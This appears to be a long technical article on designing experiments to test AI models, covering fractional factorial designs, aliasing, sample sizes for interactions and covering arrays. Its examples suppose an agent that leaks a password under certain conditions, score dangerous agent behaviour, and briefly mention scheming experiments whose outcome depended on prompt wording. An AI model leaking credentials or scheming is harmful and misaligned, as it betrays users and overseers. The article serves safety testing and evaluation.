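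One-at-a-time tests also measure every effect against a baseline that may be unusual. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) studied how five published improvements to the design and training of a small language model affected its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Adding an extra gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as one of the other improvements did on average. But across 16 combinations of the five changes, the gate's average effect was +0.002, which is within the noise. A developer who had tested each change separately would probably have kept the gate.

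If every case in deployment is close to the baseline, the effect at the baseline is the right one to measure. Otherwise there is little reason to change one attribute at a time, except that the results are easy to explain.

### An interaction that passes for a main effect

Designs with few combinations can produce false findings. Take the loan model with approval probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.90, and add a third attribute, whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name. Suppose the model ignores the name completely. A full factorial has eight combinations, and the tester runs these four:

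| Income | Job | Name | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Temporary | Man's | 0.20 |
| High | Temporary | Woman's | 0.50 |
| Low | Permanent | Woman's | 0.35 |
| High | Permanent | Man's | 0.90 |

The choice looks fair because each level appears twice and, for any two attributes, every pair of levels appears once. The estimated effects of income (0.425) and job (0.275) are correct. But applicants with men's names average an approval probability of 0.55 and those with women's names 0.425, so the tester reports that the model favours men by 12.5 percentage points.

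This false effect is half of the 0.25 interaction contrast between income and job. If we code the levels as −1 and +1, with +1 for a high income, a permanent job and a man's name, the name column is the product of the income and job columns. The same calculation therefore estimates both the effect of the name and the interaction. The two effects are *aliases*, meaning that this design cannot separate them. Repeating each case many times would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the false 12.5 points. The other four combinations would give the opposite result, a 12.5-point advantage for women.

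The NIST handbook unintentionally shows how running only half the test cases can mislead when attributes interact. It gives eight outputs for three binary attributes and shows how to estimate the main effects from only four of them. It describes the estimates from the other four as similar but slightly different. This is true for the first attribute, where the halves give 8 and 9. For the second, one half gives 16 and the other gives −13, while all eight outputs give 1.5. The first and third attributes interact strongly, and neither half can separate this interaction from the second attribute's main effect.

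### Resolution

The *resolution* of a fractional factorial design, written as a Roman numeral, describes how bad its aliases are. In a design of resolution R, an effect of order p has no aliases of order below R − p. The loan design has resolution III, so a main effect can have a pairwise interaction as an alias. For ten binary attributes, the options are:

| Resolution | Lowest-order alias of a main effect | Lowest-order alias of a pairwise interaction | Combinations |
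|---|---|---|---|
| III | Pairwise interaction | Main effect | 12 (Plackett–Burman) or 16 |
| IV | Third-order interaction | Another pairwise interaction | 32 or 64 |
| V | Fourth-order interaction | Third-order interaction | 128 |
| Full factorial | None | None | 1,024 |

The 12-combination design only partially aliases main effects with pairwise interactions. Each interaction shifts the estimated main effects of the other eight attributes up or down by a sixth of its contrast. But 36 pairs affect each estimate. If all 36 had contrasts of 0.05 with random signs, they would typically shift the estimate by a total of 0.05.

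The usual fractions contain a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the full factorial. For ten attributes, no such fraction with 64 combinations can separate all 45 pairwise effects from one another, even though a model with every pairwise term has only 56 parameters. The number of combinations needed grows slowly after that. *Creating clear designs* lists 256 combinations for 12 to 17 attributes and 1,024 for 24 to 33, while a full factorial for 33 binary attributes would have more than eight billion. Less regular designs can be smaller. For eight attributes, NIST mentions one with 48 combinations instead of 64.

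A tester who starts with a resolution III design can later add its mirror image, with every level swapped, to remove the pairwise aliases from all the main effects. For the loan model, this adds the four missing applicants and removes the false effect of the name. For the Plackett–Burman design, it brings the total to 24 combinations. The pairwise interactions are still hard to tell from each other, so this helps a tester who wants reliable main effects more than one who wants to know which attributes interact.

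Sengupta tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations, using a resolution V design. The gains mostly added up. The largest average effect was a drop in loss of 0.098, and no change altered the benefit of another by more than about 0.024. The second figure assumes that three-way interactions are negligible, because the design can't distinguish each pairwise interaction from a three-way one. Sengupta trained every combination twice and the results agreed closely, so the smaller effects are real, but the repeat runs can't show whether pairwise or three-way interactions produced them.

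### Random combinations

Conjoint experiments usually draw combinations at random, so effects that a fixed design would alias are correlated only by chance. In a random sample of N combinations of binary attributes, the correlation between the columns for two different effects is typically about 1/√N. An interaction left out of the model still distorts the estimated main effects, but the distortion varies from sample to sample and shrinks as N grows. With enough random applicants, the false effect of the name would approach zero.

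Chance correlations between attributes make estimates from small random samples less precise. With 24 random combinations of ten binary attributes, the estimated main effects have roughly twice the variance that a designed set of 24 would give. With 1,000 combinations, the variance is only about 1% higher than with a designed set of the same size. Random sampling also lets the tester decide later which interactions to estimate, and it handles attributes with many levels without special trouble. For designed sets, NIST warns that the aliases of three-level fractional designs are considerably harder to work out than those of two-level ones.

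In the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, three attributes had three levels and four had two, which gives 432 possible hotel descriptions. Each model made 3,024 choices among five hotels, so a typical description appeared 35 times. With that many repeats, an experimental design can hardly improve on random sampling.

Experimental designs are more useful when each combination is expensive to test or when some combinations aren't allowed. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, consider prompts built from optional components, such as worked examples or an instruction to check the answer. Long prompts can make a model reason worse, so every prompt contains the same small number of components. Their test on school mathematics problems used 15 components, with three in each prompt, which gives 455 allowed combinations. Standard fractional factorial designs don't apply, because they would include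 about half of the components in each prompt.

They chose 21 prompts and scored each on 200 problems. Their method keeps the design as even as possible, so each component appears in four or five prompts. But 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of components, so at least 42 pairs are never tested. This design can rank components if their effects are close to additive, but it provides no direct evidence about most of the interactions. Because every prompt has three components, it also can't show whether adding a fourth would help.

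### Distinct combinations and total calls

Xie and colleagues needed 4,200 scored answers for 21 combinations. If outputs are noisy, the number of calls can matter more than the number of combinations. Additivity also reduces the number of calls, but not in the same way as it reduces the number of combinations.

Suppose a tester wants to estimate the probability of an unsafe answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten binary attributes, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25. If the tester spreads N calls evenly over a balanced design and fits a model with P parameters, the variance of each predicted probability is at most P × 0.25/N. Setting this bound equal to 0.02² gives N = 625 × P.

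| Assumption | Parameters | Distinct combinations | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 12 | 6,875 |
| With pairwise terms | 56 | 128 | 35,000 |
| Interactions of every order | 1,024 | 1,024 | 640,000 |

Each row is correct only if the interactions it leaves out are zero. The saving comes from predicting individual combinations. If the tester wants only the average effect of each attribute, all three designs need the same number of calls, because every call contributes to every average. The tester can then avoid the aliases without making more calls by spreading them over many combinations.

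For a fixed number of calls, a new combination is usually more useful than a repeat, because it averages out the interactions that the model leaves out as well as the noise. But without repeats, the tester can't tell noise from interactions. After one training run per combination, Sengupta's model with pairwise terms had 16 coefficients for 16 results, so it fitted them perfectly and left no residuals for estimating the noise. A standard formula that assumes most effects are zero put the noise at 0.020, but repeated runs showed that it was 0.0036. Only three of the five changes had a clear effect when judged against the formula's estimate, compared with four when judged against the noise measured from repeats.

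A small number of repeats can be enough. Baig and colleagues repeated fewer than 4% of their choices. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varied the wording of prompts for a DeepSeek model and collected eight independent responses to every prompt.

O'Brien points out that the usual error calculations for pass-or-fail tests assume independent trials, so each repeat must run without earlier questions in the model's context window. If a tester asks the same question five times in one conversation, the model may copy its first answer. The noise then looks smaller than it is, and an ordinary prediction error can look like an interaction. O'Brien also advises testers to keep the system fixed during an experiment and repeat the experiment after updates. Noise can also vary between tasks. A model may define a term the same way every time but summarise a document differently on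 each attempt, so the summaries need more repeats.

A tester can also decide when to stop testing based on the results so far. Ordinary confidence intervals are misleading if the tester checks them repeatedly and uses them to choose when to stop. Molitor and colleagues developed intervals for conjoint experiments that, in large samples, stay at least approximately valid under continuous monitoring. In their simulations, these intervals often reduced the average sample size by more than 25%.

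### Why interactions need larger samples

Checking for interactions takes more calls than measuring main effects. Suppose a tester makes N calls, half at each level of a binary attribute. The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 outputs each, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction contrast with a second attribute combines four averages of N/4 outputs each, and its variance is

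4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many calls as detecting a main effect of equal size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the standard error has to be halved again, which brings the total to 16 times as many calls.

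For a yes-or-no output with probabilities near 50%, detecting a main effect of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 3,100 calls. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 12,500, and detecting one of 2.5 points takes about 50,000.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers half the main effect a reasonable default size for an interaction in medicine and psychology. For example, a treatment with an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in another has a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, it overestimates its size by a factor of more than three on average.

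The factor of 16 depends on the default assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If the effects in the two groups are 10 and 30, the interaction is as large as the main effect and the factor is four. If they are 0 and 40, the interaction is twice as large and takes no more data to detect than the main effect. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the same progression for a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with samples of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for interactions that are twice as large, equally large and half as large, respectively. An AI tester who suspects that an instruction is harmful only when the agent has a certain tool has the easiest of these cases. An effect that varies only slightly between groups makes the interaction much harder to detect.

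Baig and colleagues simulated their hotel audit before running it, to find the smallest effects they could detect with 80% probability from 3,024 choices. These were between 1.8 and 2.3 percentage points for the main effects of the seven attributes. For the interaction between guest rating and number of reviews, the minimum was 5.4 points, about 2.4 times as large as for the main effect of either attribute.

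The ratio is more than two because both attributes have three levels. A main effect compares two groups that each contain a third of the hotels, which gives a variance of 6σ²/N. The interaction compares four groups that each contain a ninth, which gives a variance of 36σ²/N. The interaction's standard error is therefore √6, or about 2.4, times as large, as in the simulation. Detecting an interaction of 2.2 points would have taken about 18,000 choices.

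### Checking additivity before relying on it

A tester can check whether an additive model predicts well enough without estimating every interaction. The procedure is to predict combinations that the model has not seen:

1. Choose the scale of the output, and decide how large a prediction error would matter.
2. Fit an additive model to a fraction of the combinations, with enough repeats to measure the noise.
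3. Use the model to predict combinations left out of the fit. Some should be random and some extreme, such as the one with every attribute at its riskiest level.
4. Run those combinations and compare the errors with what noise alone would produce.
5. If the errors are larger, add interaction terms and test the new model on fresh combinations.

In an invented example, a judge scores an agent's behaviour from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous), and a tester varies ten binary attributes of the agent's situation. Scores from repeated runs of the same situation have a standard deviation of 8 points. The tester uses the 24 combinations of a Plackett–Burman design and its mirror image, with levels labelled to exclude the combination of all ten riskier levels. Running each combination 16 times takes 384 runs.

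If the scores are additive, each prediction has a standard error of √(11 × 8²/384) = 1.4 points. The tester then runs 20 new random combinations 16 times each, so each measured average has a standard error of 8/√16 = 2 points. Noise alone should make the predictions and measured averages differ by typically √(1.4² + 2²) = 2.4 points.

Suppose the typical error is 4.4 points, and the combination of all ten riskier levels scores 9 points higher than predicted. Noise alone would produce a typical error of 2.4 points, and with 20 combinations chance would shift that by only about 0.4 points, so the additive model must be missing something. Subtracting the noise leaves a typical error of √(4.4² − 2.4²) = 3.7 points.

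One explanation is that four of the attributes reinforce each other. If each of their six pairs has an interaction contrast of 6 points, the additive model is off by a quarter of that, or 1.5 points, for each pair. It predicts too low a score when both attributes are at the same level and too high a score when they are not. In a random combination, the six errors partly cancel, and their typical total is 1.5 × √6 ≈ 3.7 points. When all four attributes are at their riskier levels, all six errors are in the same direction, and the prediction is 9 points too low. Testing only random combinations would therefore have greatly understated the model's error in the riskiest case.

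To find out which pairs are responsible, the tester needs a resolution V design. Running the 128-combination fraction three times takes another 384 runs and gives each contrast a standard error of 1.6 points, so contrasts of 6 points should stand out. Adding all 45 pairwise terms to the model would help little, because with 56 parameters the predictions would have a standard error of 3.1 points from noise alone, close to the additive model's total error of 3.9. With only the six clear terms added, the standard error falls to 1.7.

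Yes-or-no outputs are another reason to add few terms. Ham and colleagues show that a logistic regression with every pairwise term can produce invalid p-values even if the model is correct. When the largest terms are selected, some of them look large by chance, so the last step uses fresh combinations.

Sengupta's results allow a check of the prediction for an extreme combination. The baseline, with none of the five changes, was not among the 16 combinations in the design, but Sengupta trained it separately. The model with all pairwise terms, fitted to the first set of runs, predicts that adding the gate to this baseline will raise the loss by 0.001. It actually lowered the loss by 0.019. The model reproduces the loss of the gate-only combination exactly, so the whole gap of 0.020 is an error in predicting the baseline.

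Noise in repeated runs gives this error a standard error of about 0.005, so it is about four times as large as we would expect by chance. That points to interactions among three or more of the changes, which the design had to assume were negligible. The error is still only a tenth of the sum of the five average effects (0.20). The fitted model is accurate enough to identify the three most useful changes, but not to decide whether a particular combination needs the gate.

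## Covering every small combination of attributes

Fractional factorial designs measure how much each attribute matters. A tester who only wants to know whether an agent ever leaks a password doesn't need those measurements, because seeing the leak once is enough. If one or two attributes can trigger the leak, the tester needs very few tests.

A *covering array* of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t attributes appears at least once. Testers call an array of strength two *pairwise*. The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the share of these combinations it contains, so a covering array of strength t has 100% t-way coverage.

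### Nine tests instead of 81

Suppose a tester varies four attributes of an agent, each with three levels, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Any two attributes have nine pairs of levels, so a pairwise array needs at least nine tests. These nine are enough:

| Test | Goal | Tool | Oversight | User's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Search | None | Neutral |
| 2 | None | Email | Logs | Hostile |
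| 3 | None | Payments | Approval | Urgent |
| 4 | Short-term | Search | Logs | Urgent |
| 5 | Short-term | Email | Approval | Neutral |
| 6 | Short-term | Payments | None | Hostile |
| 7 | Long-term | Search | Approval | Hostile |
| 8 | Long-term | Email | None | Urgent |
| 9 | Long-term | Payments | Logs | Neutral |

In the table, the levels of each attribute are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The first two columns, goal and tool, run through all nine pairs of levels. The third column is the remainder when goal + tool is divided by 3, and the fourth is the remainder when goal + 2 × tool is divided by 3. The four attributes form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test contains six of them, and the nine tests together contain each one exactly once.

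Such a perfect fit is rare. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, uses ten tests, one more than the minimum, for a web shop with four three-level components. Covering arrays can also leave out impossible combinations, such as an agent that has no email tool but may send emails without approval.

Suppose the agent leaks a password whenever it has a long-term goal and an email tool. Test 8 will reveal the leak, but it contains six pairs that appear in no other test, so the tester can't yet tell which pair is responsible. The tester can rerun test 8 four times, changing one attribute each time. The leak stops when the goal or the tool changes and continues when the oversight or the tone changes.

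If the leak occurs only when three attributes each take a particular level, the array may miss it. Any three attributes have 27 possible combinations of levels, and the nine tests cover nine of them, so the chance of including the right combination is one in three.

### Ten binary attributes

For ten binary attributes, six tests cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
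| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first test sets every attribute to 0, which covers 00 for every pair. In the other five tests, each attribute's column has three 1s. There are exactly ten ways to place three 1s in five rows, so each of the ten attributes gets a different column. Any two columns share at least one 1, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, and this covers 11. Since the two columns differ but have the same number of 1s, each also has a 1 where the other has a 0, which covers 10 and 01.

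Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list the smallest possible sizes, or the range in which the smallest size must lie. For ten attributes they are:

| Strength | Fewest tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 96 to 116 |
| 10 (every combination) | 1,024 |

Covering all pairs therefore takes six tests, fewer than the 11 needed to estimate an additive model of ten attributes. The six tests can show that some pair causes a failure, but they are too few to estimate each attribute's separate effect.

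The 12-test Plackett–Burman design contains every combination of any three attributes, and adding its mirror image gives 24 tests that contain every combination of any four. A tester who runs either design to fit an additive model also gets a covering array of the smallest possible size, of strength three or four respectively, without running extra tests.

### How the number of tests grows

Covering more attributes takes few extra tests. When the goal is to cover all pairs of binary attributes, the maximum number of attributes that n tests can handle is the number of ways to choose n/2 items, rounded up, from n − 1. Six tests cover up to 10 attributes, 10 tests cover up to 126, and 14 tests cover up to 1,716. For any fixed strength, the minimum number of tests grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attributes.

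Raising the strength requires many more tests. If every attribute has v levels, a covering array of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests, so raising the strength by one multiplies this minimum by v. *Partial Covering Arrays* gives a general upper bound on the number of tests needed that grows like (t − 1)vᵗ log k for k attributes. When attributes have different numbers of levels, the minimum is at least the product of the t largest of those numbers. O'Brien's document-answering system has six attributes, of which three have four levels and the rest have fewer, so covering all pairs takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 tests and covering all triples takes at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, out of 1,152 combinations.

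Finding the minimum number of tests can be very hard. In *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, Hiess and Kampel (2025) proved that 18 tests are the fewest that cover all triples of 17 to 20 binary attributes, using a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. Testers rarely need the minimum, though, and software can quickly produce arrays that are close to it. For example, one array in NIST's online library has nine tests, when the minimum is eight.

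### The assumption behind covering arrays

A covering array of strength t assumes that no failure needs more than t attributes to trigger it. Either this assumption or additivity can hold without the other. A leak that requires both a long-term goal and an email tool is a strong interaction, but a pairwise array is certain to include that combination. An additive score, however, may cross a cut-off only when many attributes are at their riskier levels, and a small array can easily miss that combination.

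The trigger must also cause the leak whatever the other attributes are. If human approval prevents the leak, the absence of approval is a third condition for it. A pairwise array might then combine the long-term goal with the email tool only in a test that also has human approval, and the agent would pass.

### Evidence from software faults

The main support for this assumption comes from studies of ordinary software by Richard Kuhn and others at NIST. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) points out that if each fault in a system depends on n or fewer parameters, and each parameter has a small set of discrete values, testing all combinations of n parameters is effectively as good as testing everything.

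The share of faults that small combinations can reveal varies between systems. In 15 years of medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the defects, all triples 99%, and all combinations of four 100%. In a web server, single values, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to about 70%, and triples to almost 90%.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe an earlier test of an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that kept the planner from finding a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Testing pairs is therefore sometimes not enough, even in conventional software.

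In six studies, the maximum number of conditions needed to trigger a failure ranged from four to six. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive" and notes that researchers had planted the errors in one of the six systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the *interaction rule* and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Fault reports may also understate how many failures have complex triggers, because a failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once may never occur in use.

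More recently, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs such as grep and Linux, and found that coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set would find.

The pattern in ordinary software plausibly arises because programmers usually write conditions that mention only a few variables. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute, which in code is a single condition with two parts. A neural network has no such written conditions, and each of its neurons can combine thousands of numbers, so the interaction rule needs separate evidence for learned models.

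### Combinations missing from the training data

One way to adapt coverage to learned models is to compare the combinations in two datasets, instead of comparing one dataset with everything possible. *Set-difference coverage* is the share of the t-way combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other:

(number of combinations in dataset A but not in dataset B) / (number of combinations in dataset A)

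If the test data contain 50 pairs of levels and five of them never occur in the training data, the set-difference coverage is 10%. Despite the name, a higher value means the training data cover less of the test data.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network to read upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map made by a second network that grouped similar images. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its attribute values never appeared together in the training data. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network read 49% of covered images correctly and 18% of uncovered ones. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

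This method is useful for finding hard test cases, but part of its success comes from the choice of attributes. The digit itself is one of them, so a rotated 6 counts as uncovered if it lies in a part of the map where the training data contain only 9s. The network is also likely to read that image as a 9. When the researchers left out map position, coverage no longer correlated with error.

It also matters which dataset's combinations are checked against the other's. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0 to 28%. The share of the rotated images' combinations missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% at every rotation from 15 degrees up, even though it seems the more natural warning sign.

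Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the same relationship in six other datasets, including ones on wine and breast cancer. Correctly and incorrectly classified cases differed in coverage for almost every dataset and classifier. Changing how the inputs were represented widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons and narrowed it in three.

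However, the gap may be largely due to group size. The measure was the share of training combinations missing from a group of test cases, and more are missing from a small group than from a large one. Most of the classifiers were right more often than wrong, so the misclassified group was usually smaller. This would also explain why the gap tended to grow with accuracy.

### Changing an image and a question together

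A more direct test of covering arrays is to run every combination, then check what a smaller set would have missed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this with four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It damaged each image in one of five ways, such as blur or noise, and each question in one of five ways, such as typing errors or changed capitals. Each kind of damage had four strengths, so there were 20 versions of each image, 20 versions of each question and 400 ways to combine them. With 1,500 questions, this produced 2.6 million answers.

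Testing one change at a time missed many failures. Qwen3-VL answered 658 questions correctly in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes. For 26% of these questions, it failed on at least one of the 400 combinations, although it failed only 0.4% of the combined tests. In one example from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, slight blur and a few confused characters each left the answer "black" unchanged, but together they changed it to "brown".

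Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with 25 combined tests per question. For the covering arrays, they used four attributes: the kind and strength of image damage, and the kind and strength of text damage. Covering every pair of attribute values takes at least 5 × 5 = 25 tests, and they averaged the results of 64 such arrays.

| How to choose the 25 tests | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
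|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that failed most often in other models | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays were better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest damage. Testing only the strongest damage still misses some failures. Of the questions each model passed under all 25 combinations of maximum damage, Qwen2.5-VL failed 14% and Qwen3-VL failed 11% on a milder combination.

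These results also give an upper limit on how many failures have simple triggers. If two of the four attributes were enough to make a question fail, every one of the 64 arrays would find that failure. The worst array found 41% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL, so at most those shares can have a two-attribute trigger. The other failures must depend on three or four attributes. In the software studies, pairs were usually enough to trigger at least 70% of faults.

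The comparison with software is rough, because these models have at most 8 billion parameters and the tests cover only one kind of task. The way the researchers damaged the questions may also have complicated the triggers. Stronger typing errors can fall on different letters instead of adding to the weaker ones, so a model may answer a question correctly at strength four but not at strength three.

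### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

A tester can use the results from small combinations to predict the results of larger ones, instead of relying on the small ones to reveal every failure. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, ran every test with one or two changes to the input and trained a random forest on the results to predict tests with three or four. Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations, of which 91 have at most two changes and 125 have three.

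They first considered a simpler prediction. If a model is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. This prediction is additive in log-probabilities. A tester can check it on pairs of changes before relying on it for triples. The random forest is meant for cases where the changes interact.

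Across five tasks, the forest predicted average accuracy with less than 7% error, and the method saved 60–80% of the model runs. The largest error in any region examined was about 11 percentage points, in the region where all three changes were strong and the forest was trained on none of the tests. A forest can only average results from its training data, so it is poorly suited to predicting a sharp drop that first appears with the third change.

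Four of the five tasks used images. In the fifth, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, judged whether two questions had the same meaning after edits such as typing errors and synonyms. The method predicts the share of inputs that a model gets right, but a safety tester usually needs to know more than that. In Wan and Wang's data, an average failure rate of 0.4% was compatible with failures in a quarter of the questions, and an accurate prediction of the average would not have found them.

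Testers have begun to use combinatorial methods on large language models too, as Qin, Cui and colleagues note. But none of the studies described here runs an experiment like Wan and Wang's on text-only models, so the share of those models' failures triggered by a combination of two attributes is unknown.

### Failures that occur only sometimes

A covering array guarantees that a triggering combination appears, but not that the model fails when it does. Cody and colleagues warn that running each combination once may be inadequate for a model with random outputs. Suppose a long-term goal and an email tool together make an agent leak a password in 10% of runs. If the pair appears in only one test and the tester runs it once, the chance of missing the leak is 90%. The chance of seeing it at least once in r runs is

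1 − 0.9ʳ

which reaches 95% at r = 29. If the leak occurs in only 5% of runs, it takes 59.

The tester can repeat the whole array, but repeating the smallest array does not always take the fewest runs. In the six-test array for ten binary attributes, some pairs appear only once, so 29 appearances of every pair require 6 × 29 = 174 runs. In the 12-test Plackett–Burman design, every pair appears three times, so ten repeats give each pair 30 appearances in 120 runs. They also cover every triple at least ten times. No design could use far fewer runs, because two binary attributes have four pairs of levels and each run covers only one of them, so 29 appearances of each require at least 4 × 29 = 116 runs.

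Another option is an array that contains every combination at least λ times. Hiess and Kampel call λ the array's *index*. Such an array can test each pair with different levels of the other attributes instead of repeating identical tests, which also helps if one of those levels would prevent the failure.

More runs also produce more failures that have nothing to do with the combination. If an agent leaks in 1% of runs regardless of the attributes, 120 runs will produce about one leak. The tester then has to rerun the failing combination and compare its failure rate with those of other combinations.

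Random failures don't explain the gaps that Wan and Wang found. When they reran every failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% occurred again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passing tests failed.

### How the tester divides the inputs

The guarantee applies only to the attributes and levels the tester has listed. In Wan and Wang's experiment, a pairwise array needs 25 tests if the kind and strength of damage are separate attributes. If instead each damaged version of the image is a level of one attribute, and each damaged version of the question is a level of another, there are two attributes with 20 levels each. A pairwise array then needs all 400 tests and finds every failure in the set. Both arrays have 100% pairwise coverage, so this figure means little unless the tester reports the list of attributes.

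The problem is worse for text, because an instruction can be worded in countless ways. If one attribute is whether the prompt tells an agent to act independently, an array will pair both levels with every tool. But it will use only one wording of the instruction, and another may have a different effect, as it did in the scheming experiments that Elstner summarises.

A tester can check the list of attributes by writing several versions of the same combination. If some versions consistently pass and others consistently fail, the list is missing an attribute that matters. The tester can then add wording as an attribute with several levels, which may add only a few tests if other attributes already have as many levels.

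### Coverage of neurons

Some researchers measure coverage inside the network so that they don't have to choose which input attributes to cover. In its simplest form, *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. DeepCT extends this to combinations of neurons.

Tests with high neuron coverage don't necessarily find many defects. In 2019, Li and colleagues found no correlation between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number that the network misclassified. They argued that most combinations of activations arise only from artificial inputs. Wan and Wang cite later work in which raising neuron coverage was not associated with finding more defects, so they judged their own tests by the failures those tests revealed.

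Cody and colleagues present their rotated digits as a rebuttal of Li's criticism, arguing that covering the input is equivalent to covering a network's first layer. But they compared only two datasets and measured four attributes they had chosen themselves, including the correct answer. Their result supports covering hand-chosen attributes but provides little evidence about covering neurons. If networks store features as directions that involve many neurons, individual neurons are also a poor choice of attributes.

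### Higher strength and a better order

When covering every pair of attributes is not enough, a stronger array can cover larger combinations. For ten binary attributes, this takes fairly few tests. Going from strength two to four raises the number from 6 to 24, and strength six needs at most 116. Attributes with many levels need many more tests, even when there are few attributes. In Wan and Wang's experiment, covering all triples would take at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests per question, and covering all combinations of four attributes would take the full 400.

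The order of the tests can matter more than coverage when only a few can be run. Ten combined tests per question found about 70% of the affected questions in the two Qwen models when the tests were ranked by other models' failures, and about 30% when they started with the strongest damage. By 200 tests, the difference had almost disappeared. Ranking by past failures suits a developer who tests successive versions of a model and already has the old results. Collecting those results from scratch took between 327,000 and 420,000 calls, and the ranking may work poorly for a kind of failure that first appears in the new model.

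## Failures that an additive model or a small test set misses

An additive model can predict outputs well on average and still miss a rare combination of features that causes a severe failure, because rare cases barely affect the average. A small test set may not include that combination. Some failures appear suddenly in a single combination, while others build up gradually over many features, and a test that catches one kind can easily miss the other.

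### One failing combination out of 1,024

Suppose a judge scores how risky an agent's behaviour is, and ten binary attributes of the agent's situation each add either 0 or about 0.14 to the score. These shifts give the scores a variance of about 10 × 0.07² ≈ 0.05. Now suppose that one of the 1,024 combinations makes the agent do something disastrous, which adds another 1 to the score. The variance of this jump is

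(1/1,024) × (1 − 1/1,024) ≈ 0.00098

The Fourier expansion of the jump has 1,023 coefficients besides the constant, all of the same size. Only ten of them belong to single attributes, so main effects explain 10/1,023, or about 1%, of the jump's variance. The additive model misses the other 99%, but this is tiny compared with the variance that it does explain:

R² ≈ 1 − 0.00097/(0.05 + 0.00098) ≈ 0.98

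The additive model's typical error across all combinations is 0.03, but its error on the disastrous combination is 0.99. Even the best additive fit to data from every combination raises the prediction for that case by only about 0.01.

A tester with less data would probably miss the disaster. A Plackett–Burman design and its mirror image, 24 combinations in total, have a 2% chance of including it, and a 128-combination fraction has a 12.5% chance. If the disaster is in neither the fitted cases nor the cases held out to check the fit, the additive model appears perfect.

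If each test draws a combination at random, the chance that N tests all miss the disaster is (1,023/1,024)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of hitting it, this has to equal 0.05, so

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1,023/1,024) ≈ 3,070

That is three times as many tests as running every combination once, because random draws repeat. A tester who avoids repeats still needs 973 tests for the same 95% chance, nearly as many as testing every combination.

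If a failure occurs in a small share p of inputs, a tester needs about 3/p random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 20 binary attributes and one failing combination, that is about 3.1 million tests.

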